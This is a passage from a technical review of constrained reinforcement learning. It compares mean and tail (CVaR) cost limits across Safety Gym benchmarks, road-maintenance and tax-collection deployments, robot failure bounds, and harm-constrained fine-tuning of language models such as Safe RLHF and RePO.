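*CSPO* reports the *interquartile mean*, which makes such failures harder to see. This measure drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Researchers use it because one odd run can distort an ordinary mean. But if one agent in five fails, its results make up the top fifth of the costs, so they are all dropped. The reported costs of 24 or 25 therefore describe a typical agent and are little help in estimating how often training produces a dangerous one.

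### What the spreads imply about the worst episodes

The studies above report means and standard deviations, but no CVaR. Still, the two numbers limit what the tail can look like. Let μ be the mean cost and σ the standard deviation. If no episode costs more than m, then Z² ≤ mZ in every episode. Averaging both sides gives μ² + σ² ≤ mμ, so at least one episode must cost

μ + σ²/μ

or more. On the Point goal task, Liu and colleagues report a cost of 19.4 ± 41.4 for CPO. The mean is comfortably below 25, yet at least one test episode cost 108 or more. On the Car goal task, the cost was 29.6 ± 108.5. Here the mean exceeds the limit by less than 5, and at least one episode cost 427 or more.

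There is also an upper bound. Suppose the worst share 1−α of episodes has an average cost of m. The difference between this group and the rest alone contributes (m − μ)²(1−α)/α to the variance. Since the variance is σ², the CVaR at level α is at most

μ + σ√(α/(1−α)).

At level 0.95 the square root is about 4.36. For SAC-SGPC on the Walker task, the bound is 1.5 + 4.36 × 3.1 = 15. The worst 5 per cent of its test episodes therefore cost at most 15 on average, which is below the mean limit of 25, so it would also have passed a CVaR test with that limit. The same calculation puts the CVaR below the mean limit for five of the 16 results of the two SGPC versions, all on movement tasks, and for only one of the 40 results of the existing off-policy methods. A bound above the limit does not show that a method would fail the CVaR test, because the true CVaR may be well below the bound.

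Navigation costs have wider tails. Their standard deviations are mostly close to the mean or above it, even for the SGPC versions. If the costs followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, an agent with a mean of 21.3 would exceed 25 in about 31 per cent of episodes, and its CVaR at level 0.95 would be about 85. An agent with a mean of 12.6 would exceed 25 in about 14 per cent of episodes, with a CVaR of about 50. This model is rough, but it shows that an agent can comply with the mean limit and still exceed 25 in many episodes.

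### Agents trained under a tail limit

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, developed a method for a broad family of risk measures. An *optimized certainty equivalent* of a cost Z has the form

min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

where g is a function that the designer chooses. Setting g(u) = u⁺/(1−α) gives the CVaR formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Their experiments used this case.

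They apply the measure to the cost of a single step, drawn at random from the agent's discounted visits, instead of the total cost of an episode. This makes the problem much easier because, for a fixed t, the limit on CVaR becomes an ordinary expected cost limit with the modified cost t + (c(s,a) − t)⁺/(1−α), so the agent doesn't have to track the cost it has already accumulated. The duality gap for that fixed t is zero if some policy stays strictly below the limit. The algorithm alternates between training a policy with PPO at the current t and λ, collecting new episodes, and adjusting t and λ. Each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy, which makes the method slower than its risk-neutral counterparts.

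The simplification has a drawback when the cost of a step is 0 or 1, as in the navigation experiments, because a tail limit on single steps is then equivalent to a mean limit. If a share p of steps is unsafe, and p is at most 1−α, the CVaR at level α is p/(1−α). A limit of 0.25 on the CVaR at level 0.90 therefore means p ≤ 0.025, which, apart from discounting, is Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. This limit can't separate policy A, which has a cost of 25 in every episode, from policy B, which has a cost of 500 in one episode out of twenty, because both are unsafe in 2.5 per cent of steps.

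The comparison in these experiments was with PPO without any cost limit, on the simplest robot:

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | CVaR limit: reward | CVaR limit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 21.9 | 45.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Circle | 60.2 | 206.7 | 39.2 | 0 |
| Button | 24.3 | 150.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Push | 0.9 | 38.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

The constrained agents had no unsafe steps. They gave up 38 per cent of the reward on the Goal task, 35 per cent on Circle and 89 per cent on Button, and earned more than PPO on Push. Lee and colleagues point out that none of the constrained PPO-based methods in the benchmark's published results reached zero. But those methods normally have an allowance of 25 per episode, and an agent that maximises reward will use an allowance if it can. The difference in cost may therefore reflect a stricter requirement and have nothing to do with the tail. Testing this would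 require training an agent on the same tasks under a mean limit close to zero.

Each figure in the table is also an average over only ten episodes. An agent that has an unsafe episode 26 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of ten safe episodes in a row, so a zero in the table doesn't rule out a fair amount of risk.

Lee and colleagues' experiments on speed are more relevant to the tail, because speed varies continuously and the CVaR of a single step depends on the agent's highest speeds. They added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the action range, and trained agents for up to 18 million steps. As the theory predicts, the variable t settled at the matching upper quantile of the speeds later measured over 100 episodes. The agents also moved more cautiously than unconstrained PPO. This confirms that the algorithm controls the intended quantity,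 but again the experiments included no agent with a limit on average speed for comparison.

### SteinGate and the problem of two changes at once

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) agree that a mean limit can hide rare disasters, but they have doubts about estimating the tail directly. Costly episodes are rare and each policy update changes their distribution, so the estimates can become so unstable that training swings between excessive caution and failure.

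Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. The designer specifies how often an episode may cost nothing, how often it may reach the limit, and how the remaining costs should be spread in between. A statistic called the *Stein discrepancy* measures how far the observed costs are from this reference. It leads to a bound of the form

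risk of the policy ≤ risk of the reference + constant × discrepancy,

where risk is the expected value of a function that gives high costs extra weight. Suppose the function approximates the probability of reaching the limit, the reference allows 2 per cent, and the second term is 3 per cent. The policy's risk is then at most 5 per cent. While the bound is within the permitted risk, the agent improves its reward. Otherwise it ignores reward and reduces cost until the bound is acceptable again.

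Before making the comparison, the algorithm replaces each episode's cost C with min(C/d, 1). With a limit of 25, an episode that costs 26 and one that costs 500 both become 1. The method therefore controls how often episodes reach the limit, but not how far they exceed it. Despite its emphasis on catastrophes, it is closer to a chance constraint than to a CVaR limit. Chemingui and colleagues defend the clipping by arguing that once an episode exceeds the budget, the violation itself matters more than its exact size. That is reasonable for a contract with a fixed penalty, but less so for collisions.

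In the reported experiments, SteinGate made violations during training less frequent and less severe than did methods based on the mean or methods that model the tail, while earning competitive rewards. The lower severity must be a side effect, perhaps because the agent stops pursuing reward sooner. The improvement is also hard to attribute to tail sensitivity, because SteinGate differs from a Lagrangian method both in what it limits and in how it enforces the limit. It switches between two modes instead of adjusting a penalty weight. An agent that switched modes whenever its *average* cost exceeded 25 might have achieved part of the same improvement, and training one would separate the two effects.

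### A lower mean limit as the comparison

A limit on the tail is stricter than a limit of the same value on the mean. If costs are roughly exponential, the CVaR at level 0.95 is about four times the mean. An agent that keeps its CVaR at 25 then has a mean cost of about 6, so it will look much safer than an agent with a mean limit of 25 and will probably get less reward. A fair comparison would use an agent with a mean limit of about 6. If that agent has the same tail and the same reward, constraining CVaR has no advantage over constraining the mean.

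Liu and colleagues happen to provide the mean-limit half of such a comparison, because they repeated their experiments with limits of 15 and 5. On the Point goal task, three of the existing methods gave these results:

| Method | Limit 25: reward | Cost | Limit 15: reward | Cost | Limit 5: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-Lagrangian | 23.5 | 24.1 ± 22.0 | 23.9 | 15.8 ± 17.8 | 22.7 | 4.1 ± 7.6 |
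| CVPO | 26.8 | 24.9 ± 25.3 | 26.4 | 17.8 ± 18.9 | 25.8 | 7.3 ± 11.7 |
| SAC with PID | 26.2 | 26.5 ± 24.0 | 15.0 | 8.7 ± 15.9 | 11.4 | 2.9 ± 8.6 |

For TD3-Lagrangian, lowering the limit from 25 to 5 reduced the reward by only 3 per cent, while the upper bound on its CVaR at level 0.95 fell from 120 to 37. Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO), another off-policy method for expected cost limits, lost 4 per cent of its reward but slightly exceeded the lower limit. On this task, a designer who worries about bad episodes can get much of the protection by choosing a smaller limit d, without changing the algorithm.

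This doesn't always work. SAC with PID control lost more than half its reward, and the large spread in its rewards suggests some agents learned almost nothing. On the Hopper task with a limit of 5, TD3-Lagrangian ended with an average cost of 390. A tail limit may cause similar trouble, as in the maze where an agent with a CVaR limit learned to take neither path.

The standard deviation also shrinks more slowly than the mean as the cost limit tightens. For TD3-Lagrangian, it was 0.9 times the mean at the highest limit and 1.9 times at the lowest, so the remaining cost was concentrated in fewer episodes. An agent with a CVaR limit could in principle spread the same average cost more evenly and so earn more reward at the same level of tail risk. Testing this would require comparing the two kinds of limit at equal strictness.

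### Too few episodes and no disasters

Tail estimates need many more episodes than the usual test provides. The worst 5 per cent amounts to five episodes in a test of 100, half an episode in a test of ten, and one episode in a training epoch of 20. With the exponential costs of the previous section, a CVaR estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 16, so two agents with true CVaRs of 85 and 100 are hard to tell apart. Pooling 500 episodes from five agents reduces the standard error to about 7, but it also mixes bad luck within an agent's episodes with differences between agents. A designer would respond to bad luck with a tail limit and to differences between agents with more careful testing before use.

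The tasks also involve little that is catastrophic. Each unsafe step costs 1, and no episode costs more than 1,000. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a violation did not end the episode or affect what happened next. An episode has a high cost when the robot spends a long time in a hazard, touching an obstacle or moving too fast. The robot has many chances to stop, and every extra step gives the cost critic more data. Limits on mean cost are therefore likely to look better on these tasks than on tasks where a single action causes most of the harm.

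The accident from the previous section, which costs 25,000 and happens in one episode out of 1,000, would be a harder test. A training run of 10,000 episodes would contain about ten of them, and an evaluation of 500 episodes would contain none about 61 per cent of the time.

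## Records from roads, tax collection and robots

Two American states used constrained Markov decision processes in daily work, one to plan road repairs and the other to collect unpaid taxes. Both reported gains of tens of millions of dollars. A limit on an average suited both states because one budget covered thousands of cases, so good and bad luck largely cancelled out. Robots trained with expected cost limits now operate outside simulation too, but a single robot has no other cases to offset its bad luck.

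### Arizona's roads

In the mid-1970s, Arizona's transportation department hired a consultant to develop mathematical models for maintaining its highways. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983), the models were largely complete by 1979, and the department first applied the optimisation in 1980. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes the resulting system, which produced a maintenance policy for each mile of a 7,400-mile network.

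The state in this model is the condition of the pavement, and the actions are the maintenance treatments. *20/30 Hindsight*, a later article on the system, explains that a Markov process describes how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how much it improves at different levels of funding. A linear program then finds the lowest total cost of keeping the network at specified standards, so cost is the objective and road condition is the constraint.

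A much smaller model shows how a standard can work as a limit on the share of roads in bad condition. Suppose that every mile is either good or poor. A good mile becomes poor within a year with probability 0.1, and a poor mile stays poor until the department resurfaces it. The standard allows at most 20 per cent of miles to be poor. Let q be the share of poor miles that the department resurfaces each year. In a steady state, as many miles leave the poor condition as enter it, so

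0.2q = 0.1 × 0.8,

which gives q = 0.4. On 7,400 miles, the department resurfaces 592 of its 1,480 poor miles each year. If the standard allowed only 10 per cent of miles to be poor, q would be 0.9, and the department would resurface 666 miles a year. Halving the amount of poor road would take only 12.5 per cent more work. The Federal Highway Administration points out that planning of this kind lets an agency show legislators what each level of service costs.

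The policy in this example is randomised, giving each poor mile a 40 per cent chance of new asphalt. A single mile would require a random draw, but with 1,480 poor miles the department can simply choose 592 to resurface. The linear program treats all poor miles as identical, so engineers can use local knowledge to decide which ones.

*A Statewide Pavement Management System* reports that the system saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of Arizona's budget for preserving roads, and forecasts a further $101 million in savings over the next four years. One of the paper's three authors worked for the state's transportation department and another for a consulting firm, so this isn't an outside audit. The savings also depend on an estimate of what the department would have spent without the system.

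The forecast saving deserves more caution than the first-year figure. It averages about $25 million a year, which is more than half of the preservation budget of a little over $42 million that the first-year figures imply. A saving that large is plausible only if spending would otherwise have risen steeply.

Other road agencies took up the approach. *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, by Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, reports that Alaska also based its pavement system on a Markov decision process. Arizona has since moved to a commercial web-based application, according to a guide from the Arizona Department of Transportation.

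### New York's tax debts

In December 2009, New York State began using a system that recommends what its tax department should do next about each person or business with an unpaid tax bill. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the system. Unlike Arizona's system, it learns from past cases without first estimating transition probabilities.

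The state of a case consists of about 200 features, such as the balance owed, the tax paid last year, the number of bankruptcy filings and the days since the last warrant. The department can send a letter, telephone, visit, move the case to a specialist team or do nothing. It can also issue a warrant, which is a lien on the debtor's property, or a levy, which requires a third party such as a bank to hand over money. The reward is the money collected. State law requires a warrant before a levy, so a warrant may be worth issuing even if it brings in nothing at first.

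The main limits are on staff time. A telephone call takes 0.14 hours on average, a levy 0.09 and a field visit 0.625. The call centre has 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,607 calls if its staff do nothing else. Other limits cap the number of actions directly, such as 5,000 warrants and 330 transfers to the high-value team per day.

These limits differ from the usual expected total over a run. Abe and colleagues require the average cost across the current population of taxpayers to stay within its limit at all times:

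E[c_i(s,a)] ≤ B_i for each resource i,

where s is the state of a taxpayer drawn from that population. They assume that the mix of taxpayers stays fairly stable, because collecting from some of them hardly changes the whole. If the mix were exactly stable, expected staff time would be the same every day, and this limit would be equivalent to one on the long-run average. The practical advantage is that the program knows at each round of learning which policies the limits allow, so it doesn't have to search for a Lagrange multiplier over whole runs.

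The training data covered a couple of hundred thousand taxpayers at several past dates each, about a million records in total. The program sorts the records into segments within which each action has a fairly uniform effect. For each segment x, it estimates by regression how much an action a adds to the money collected, R(x,a). A linear program then chooses M(x,a), the number of taxpayers in the segment who receive that action:

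maximise Σ R(x,a) M(x,a), subject to the limits on staff time and Σ_a M(x,a) = the number of taxpayers in x.

The allocation defines a policy that takes action a in segment x with probability M(x,a) divided by the size of the segment. The program uses this policy to estimate the value of each taxpayer's next state, adds that to the money already collected, and repeats the regression with the new totals. Because every round stays within the limits, the estimated value of a warrant depends on whether staff will have time for the levies that follow it.

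The output contains the kind of randomisation that the theory predicts. One segment held 1,625 taxpayers who had paid the year before but not recently, and who still owed a large amount that looked collectible. The system sent 201 of them to a district office and recommended no action for the other 1,424. Abe and colleagues attribute the split to limited resources. Splitting the group makes good use of staff time, but it treats taxpayers in nearly the same position very differently.

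### How much of the money came from the system

Abe and colleagues first tested the policy on historical records. They gave each past result more weight if the new policy was more likely than the old one to take the recorded action, and less if it was less likely. On this measure, the new policy collected significantly more than the old one. The test is weak because it changes one action at a time and assumes the old policy afterwards, and because it relies on estimates of how often the old policy took each action.

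*Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports that actual collections in 2010, the system's first full year, were $83 million higher than in 2009, a rise of 8.22 per cent. Because collections normally grew by 2 to 4 per cent a year, Miller and colleagues attribute $40–50 million of the increase to the system, and they expect $120–150 million from it over three years. The tax department and IBM built the system together, and their staff also wrote this assessment.

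The credit depends on what collections would have been without the system. The reported rise implies that the department collected about $1,010 million in 2009, which allows a rough comparison of baselines:

| Growth in 2010 without the system | Gain left for the system |
|---|---|
| None | $83 million |
| 2 per cent | $63 million |
| 4 per cent | $43 million |
| 6 per cent, as in 2009 | $22 million |

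Miller and colleagues reject the last row partly because a new programme matched bank accounts with lists of debtors in 2009, producing a burst of levies that they did not expect to recur. The department was also short of staff for much of 2010. Its forecast for the year was close to the first row, at 3 per cent growth, nearly all of it from the new system. Their estimate of $40–50 million is therefore fairly cautious, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the economy recovered faster than the department expected.

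Other changes also suggest that the system helped. The department issued 9 per cent fewer warrants and served 3 per cent fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22 per cent and revenue per levy by 11 per cent. Total revenue from both kinds of action also rose, whereas dropping the least promising cases would by itself raise only the revenue per action.

A controlled trial would have given stronger evidence. The software could run two models side by side until one had a statistically significant lead. Comparing the old rules with the new system this way, on similar taxpayers in the same months, would have removed the effects of the economy and of the unusual previous year.

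### Thousands of cases, one budget

Suppose that n cases have independent costs, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their means add up to nμ. Their variances also add up, so the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. Relative to the mean, the spread of the total is

σ√n / nμ = σ/(μ√n).

A hundred times as many cases therefore have a tenth of the relative spread. Policy B, which costs 500 in 5 per cent of episodes and nothing otherwise, makes a severe test because its standard deviation is more than four times its mean:

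| Independent cases | Expected total cost | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 109 | 436 per cent |
| 100 | 2,500 | 1,090 | 44 per cent |
| 10,000 | 250,000 | 10,900 | 4.4 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 | 109,000 | 0.44 per cent |

The expected total is a good estimate of the bill for a million such cases, but the bill for a single case is either zero or 500.

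New York's call centre is well within the safe range. If it plans 1,607 calls for its 225 hours, and call lengths have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the day's total has a standard deviation of about 5.6 hours, or 2.5 per cent. On a bad day, staff would work a little overtime or leave some calls for the next morning.

A limit on the tail would change very little here. If the department wanted the worst 5 per cent of days to average no more than 225 hours, it would have to plan about 1,526 calls a day instead of 1,607, a reduction of 5 per cent. (This treats the daily total as normally distributed, which is reasonable for so many calls.)

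The cancellation depends on independence, and road conditions are less independent than telephone calls. If each of 7,400 miles is poor with probability 0.2, independently, the share of poor miles has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. But one harsh winter damages many miles at once. If the conditions of any two miles have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation rises to 4 percentage points, and adding more miles barely reduces it. An agency with a strict standard would then need a safety margin or a model that includes the weather. Most of the harm is repairable, though. If a bad winter pushes the network below standard, the department can resurface more miles the next summer.

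The deployed system's average limits applied to its own resources. They didn't protect individual taxpayers, just as a robot's idle days don't protect the people who work beside it on busy days. To protect taxpayers, the designers used a catalogue of about 300 legal and business rules that strictly limited which actions the system could take in each case. One rule forbade a levy on a taxpayer without at least one completed warrant, and another forbade contact by mail while a recent promise to pay was active.

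### The missing comparison

The savings in both states are measured against earlier practice, so they can't show how much came from the expected cost limit. New York replaced what Miller and colleagues call gut decisions with 200 features, a million records and a method that looks ahead. A system with the same data but a different treatment of staff time might have collected nearly as much.

In the small road model, too, a department that resurfaced every poor mile each year would treat about 673 miles, compared with 592 under the constrained plan, but only 9 per cent of its roads would be poor instead of 20. Whether the constrained plan is better depends entirely on whether the 20 per cent standard was right. A reported saving does not show that the standard was right, because a department can always save money by accepting worse roads.

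Abe and colleagues made one comparison that isolates the role of the limits, though not with tax data. They took records of fund-raising letters and of marketing by the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, and invented limits on how many people each group could contact. They then compared a method that took account of the limits throughout learning with one that ignored them while learning and applied them only when choosing the final actions.

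On the fund-raising data, the first method's final advantage was about 4 per cent of the rewards under the original policy. It also did better in the later rounds on the store's data. Including the limits in the learning therefore has some value beyond respecting them at the end. But both results are estimates from historical data, and both methods limited averages, so the results don't show how a limit on variance or on the worst cases would have performed.

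Successes are also more likely to be published than failures. The New York article appeared under the heading of the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for achievement in operations research, and an agency whose system had failed would not have entered. The two cases show that the method can work on this kind of problem, but not how often it does.

### A robot with a failure limit

For a humanoid robot that might fall or a drone that might hit a wall, the probability of failure in a single run matters, not the average over many runs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) still train their robots with a limit on expected cumulative cost, but they choose the cost so that meeting the limit also bounds this probability.

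Suppose an episode has 500 steps and the designer accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05. Each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/500 = 0.9999, and each safe step costs −δ/500 = −0.0001. The limit on the expected total is 0. Adding up the costs without discounting gives

E[number of unsafe steps] − δ ≤ 0.

By the union bound, the probability of any unsafe step is then at most 5 per cent.

With a discount factor γ below 1, early safe steps earn nearly full credit, while late unsafe steps lose less credit. The bound on the failure probability rises from δ to δ times the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on up to the last step. Over 500 steps, this factor is 1.3 at γ = 0.999, which raises a 5 per cent bound to 6.5 per cent. At γ = 0.99 the factor is about 30 and the bound becomes 150 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting made training work better in practice.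 They also give a smaller credit for safe steps that restores the original bound but makes the constraint more conservative.

The union bound also makes the constraint too strict when unsafe steps come in long runs. A robot that falls halfway through and stays on the floor has 250 unsafe steps, so the limit allows such a fall in only one episode in 5,000 instead of one in 20.

Their theory also covers limiting the failure probability directly, but when they tried this, learning tended to stall. They suspect that the signal was too sparse, since each episode shows only whether the robot stayed safe throughout. The cumulative cost gives feedback at every step. They also smoothed this cost so that a safe step earns less credit near the edge of the safe region, which encourages the robot to stay away from the edge. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the bound on the failure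 probability still holds.

Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction closest to the ordinary improvement step, subject to

αv + bᵀu + (β/2)‖u‖² ≤ 0.

Here v is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, b is the gradient of the expected cost, u is the direction, and α and β are positive constants. If v is negative, an update may raise the expected cost, but only by part of the remaining margin. If v is positive, the update must lower the expected cost. The quadratic term allows for curvature in the cost.

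With enough sampled episodes for each update, the expected cost stays close to the limit throughout training with high probability, apart from any bias in the estimates. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates of at most 1 in each coordinate, an error of 0.1 and a failure chance of 0.001 per update, the formula requires about 400 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. Their robot experiments therefore test a practical implementation that the theorem doesn't cover.

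They trained the policies in simulation, with five random seeds. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on height or posture, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to reach changing targets among moving obstacles. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is more informative for a single robot than the average cost. By this measure, their method was much safer than ordinary PPO at walking, with similar reward by the end of training. At squatting, it was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty was the right size. With the constraint, nobody had to find that size by trial and error for each task.

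The policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further training. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and they show it evading two approaching obstacles. They also show the humanoid squatting and crawling within the height limits. In the main text, they present these runs as successes but do not give the number of hardware trials or failures.

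Without that number, successful runs are weak evidence about whether a failure limit is met, as were the ten simulated episodes without an unsafe step. If trials are independent, twenty without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
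| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

With ten-second episodes like those in training, the trials in the first row could be run in an afternoon, and those in the last row would take more than eight hours of continuous running, not counting resets or repairs. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot, because a thousand runs without a failure on a laboratory floor can't be used to estimate the failure rate on a wet pavement.

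## Language models trained under an expected harm limit

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences can be modeled as a constrained Markov decision process. The prompt is the initial state. Each action adds one *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the next state is the text so far. The episode ends when the response is complete. A learned reward model scores the response for helpfulness, and a learned cost model scores it for harm. The limit applies to the average harm score over prompts and responses. A chatbot answers enough prompts to make that average predictable, but each user sees only a few of the answers, so the average for one user can exceed the limit.

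### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a single reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, so each person has to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset that records the two judgements separately, and applied PPO-Lagrangian to the open model Alpaca-7B. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) developed the full method on the same model.

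Their annotators first labelled each response harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69 per cent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 per cent of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and labels train the cost model C. Both follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two responses have costs of 2 and −1, people should judge the first more harmful with probability σ(3), about 95 per cent, where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). For each pair, with w the more harmful response and l the less harmful one, training minimises

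−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l)),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two place the boundary at zero, so a positive cost means "harmful".

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they limited the expected cost instead. The limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They trained the language model with PPO and updated the Lagrange multiplier by

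ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + αλ_k(J_C − d),

estimating J_C from a moving average of recent costs. With λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost 5 above the limit raises λ by 22 per cent. Unlike the ordinary update, this rule never lets λ reach zero.

From the second round on, researchers also tested the latest model with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training data. After three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that people labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89 per cent of direct comparisons for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

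The improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also used new prompts, new labels and new reward and cost models. A comparison with fixed penalties tests the constraint more directly. Of seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100, the highest and lowest sacrificed one goal for the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both goals, but less than Safe RLHF did. Only those two weights lay between 0.5 and 5, so a finer search might have found a weight that came closer to Safe RLHF.

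### What followed

Several later methods keep the mean limit but enforce it differently. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts the limit to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses DPO, and notes the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train three models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier scheme to models that process both images and text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation.

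Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on expected cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still limits expected cost, but requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, because that cost is estimated from a finite sample.

The original formulation is still a standard test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a language model of only 70 million parameters, using Safe RLHF's public reward and cost models.

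It is unclear whether any developer of leading models trains them under an explicit cost limit. The earlier work that Dai and colleagues describe, including Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, combined separate scores using hand-tuned weights, which is closer to a fixed penalty than to a limit. The experiments below that compare kinds of limit used models with three to seven billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

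### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and ninety answers have a cost of −2 while the other ten have a cost of +10. The average cost is (90 × (−2) + 10 × 10)/100 = −0.8, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 although ten of its answers are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

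The problem is worse here than with collisions or staff hours because harm scores can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply. A model can also offset harmful answers by making harmless ones even more cautious. Lowering the limit to −3 means the harmless answers need lower scores to offset the harmful ones, but they can still do so. If the 90 safe answers scored −5 instead of −2, the average would be −3.5, which meets the limit.

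An indicator cost, 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, removes this kind of compensation. A limit of 0.01 then allows an average of at most one harmful answer in a hundred. The harm may still be concentrated in one type of prompt. If 5 per cent of prompts concern self-harm, and the model answers 40 per cent of those badly and everything else well, its average cost is only 0.02. Haviv's objection applies here because the model receives the prompt before it answers, so harm in a known branch is allowed because other branches are safe. An attacker can choose that branch every time, so an average over training prompts is a poor guide to the harm from deliberate misuse.

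Peng and colleagues observed compensation during training. They started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although the cost model classified nearly half of its responses as harmful. Training with a limit on the mean cost did not make the language model safer. In related runs, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe at the end.

### Penalising each harmful answer

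The proposed alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with C⁺ = max(C, 0), so harmless answers no longer offset harmful ones. In the example of 100 prompts, the average of C⁺ is 10 × 10/100 = 1, and RePO detects the violation. The algorithm weighs helpfulness against cost only for the harmful responses in a batch and improves helpfulness alone for the rest.

RePO requires the average of C⁺ to be zero, so that no response is harmful. This is still an expected cost limit, and when the limit on a non-negative cost is 0, the penalty weight can only rise. Peng and colleagues accept this and cap the weight, so the algorithm can still trade a small amount of harm for enough helpfulness.

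The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The cost model scored responses to test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. Most of the responses GPT-4o judged were to other safety prompts.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
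| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca results are more informative than the Llama results because Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs on Alpaca. Even so, the cost model classed 9.4 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.9 per cent of RePO's, as would be expected if safer answers were compensating for unsafe ones in the average. On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter limit on the mean might have closed part of the gap in unsafe answers.

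The models differed in more than the clipped cost, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that alone. On Llama, RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's. On Alpaca, the baseline was the released model from the first round of Safe RLHF, which predates the limit of −3 and the prompts from deliberate attacks. The experiment doesn't show how RePO compares with the third-round model.

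*Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Llama 2-7B with average constraints made it more likely to refuse unsafe prompts than a fixed penalty did, but the probability of refusal varied more between prompts. The paper's own method, which constrains each example separately, reached a 99.8 per cent refusal rate and 96.6 per cent harmlessness, with a 45 per cent win rate against the base model on an instruction-following test. The rival method Safe-DPO reached 78.6 per cent harmlessness in a setting where its win rate fell to 15.7 per cent.

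### Limiting the tail of the harm scores

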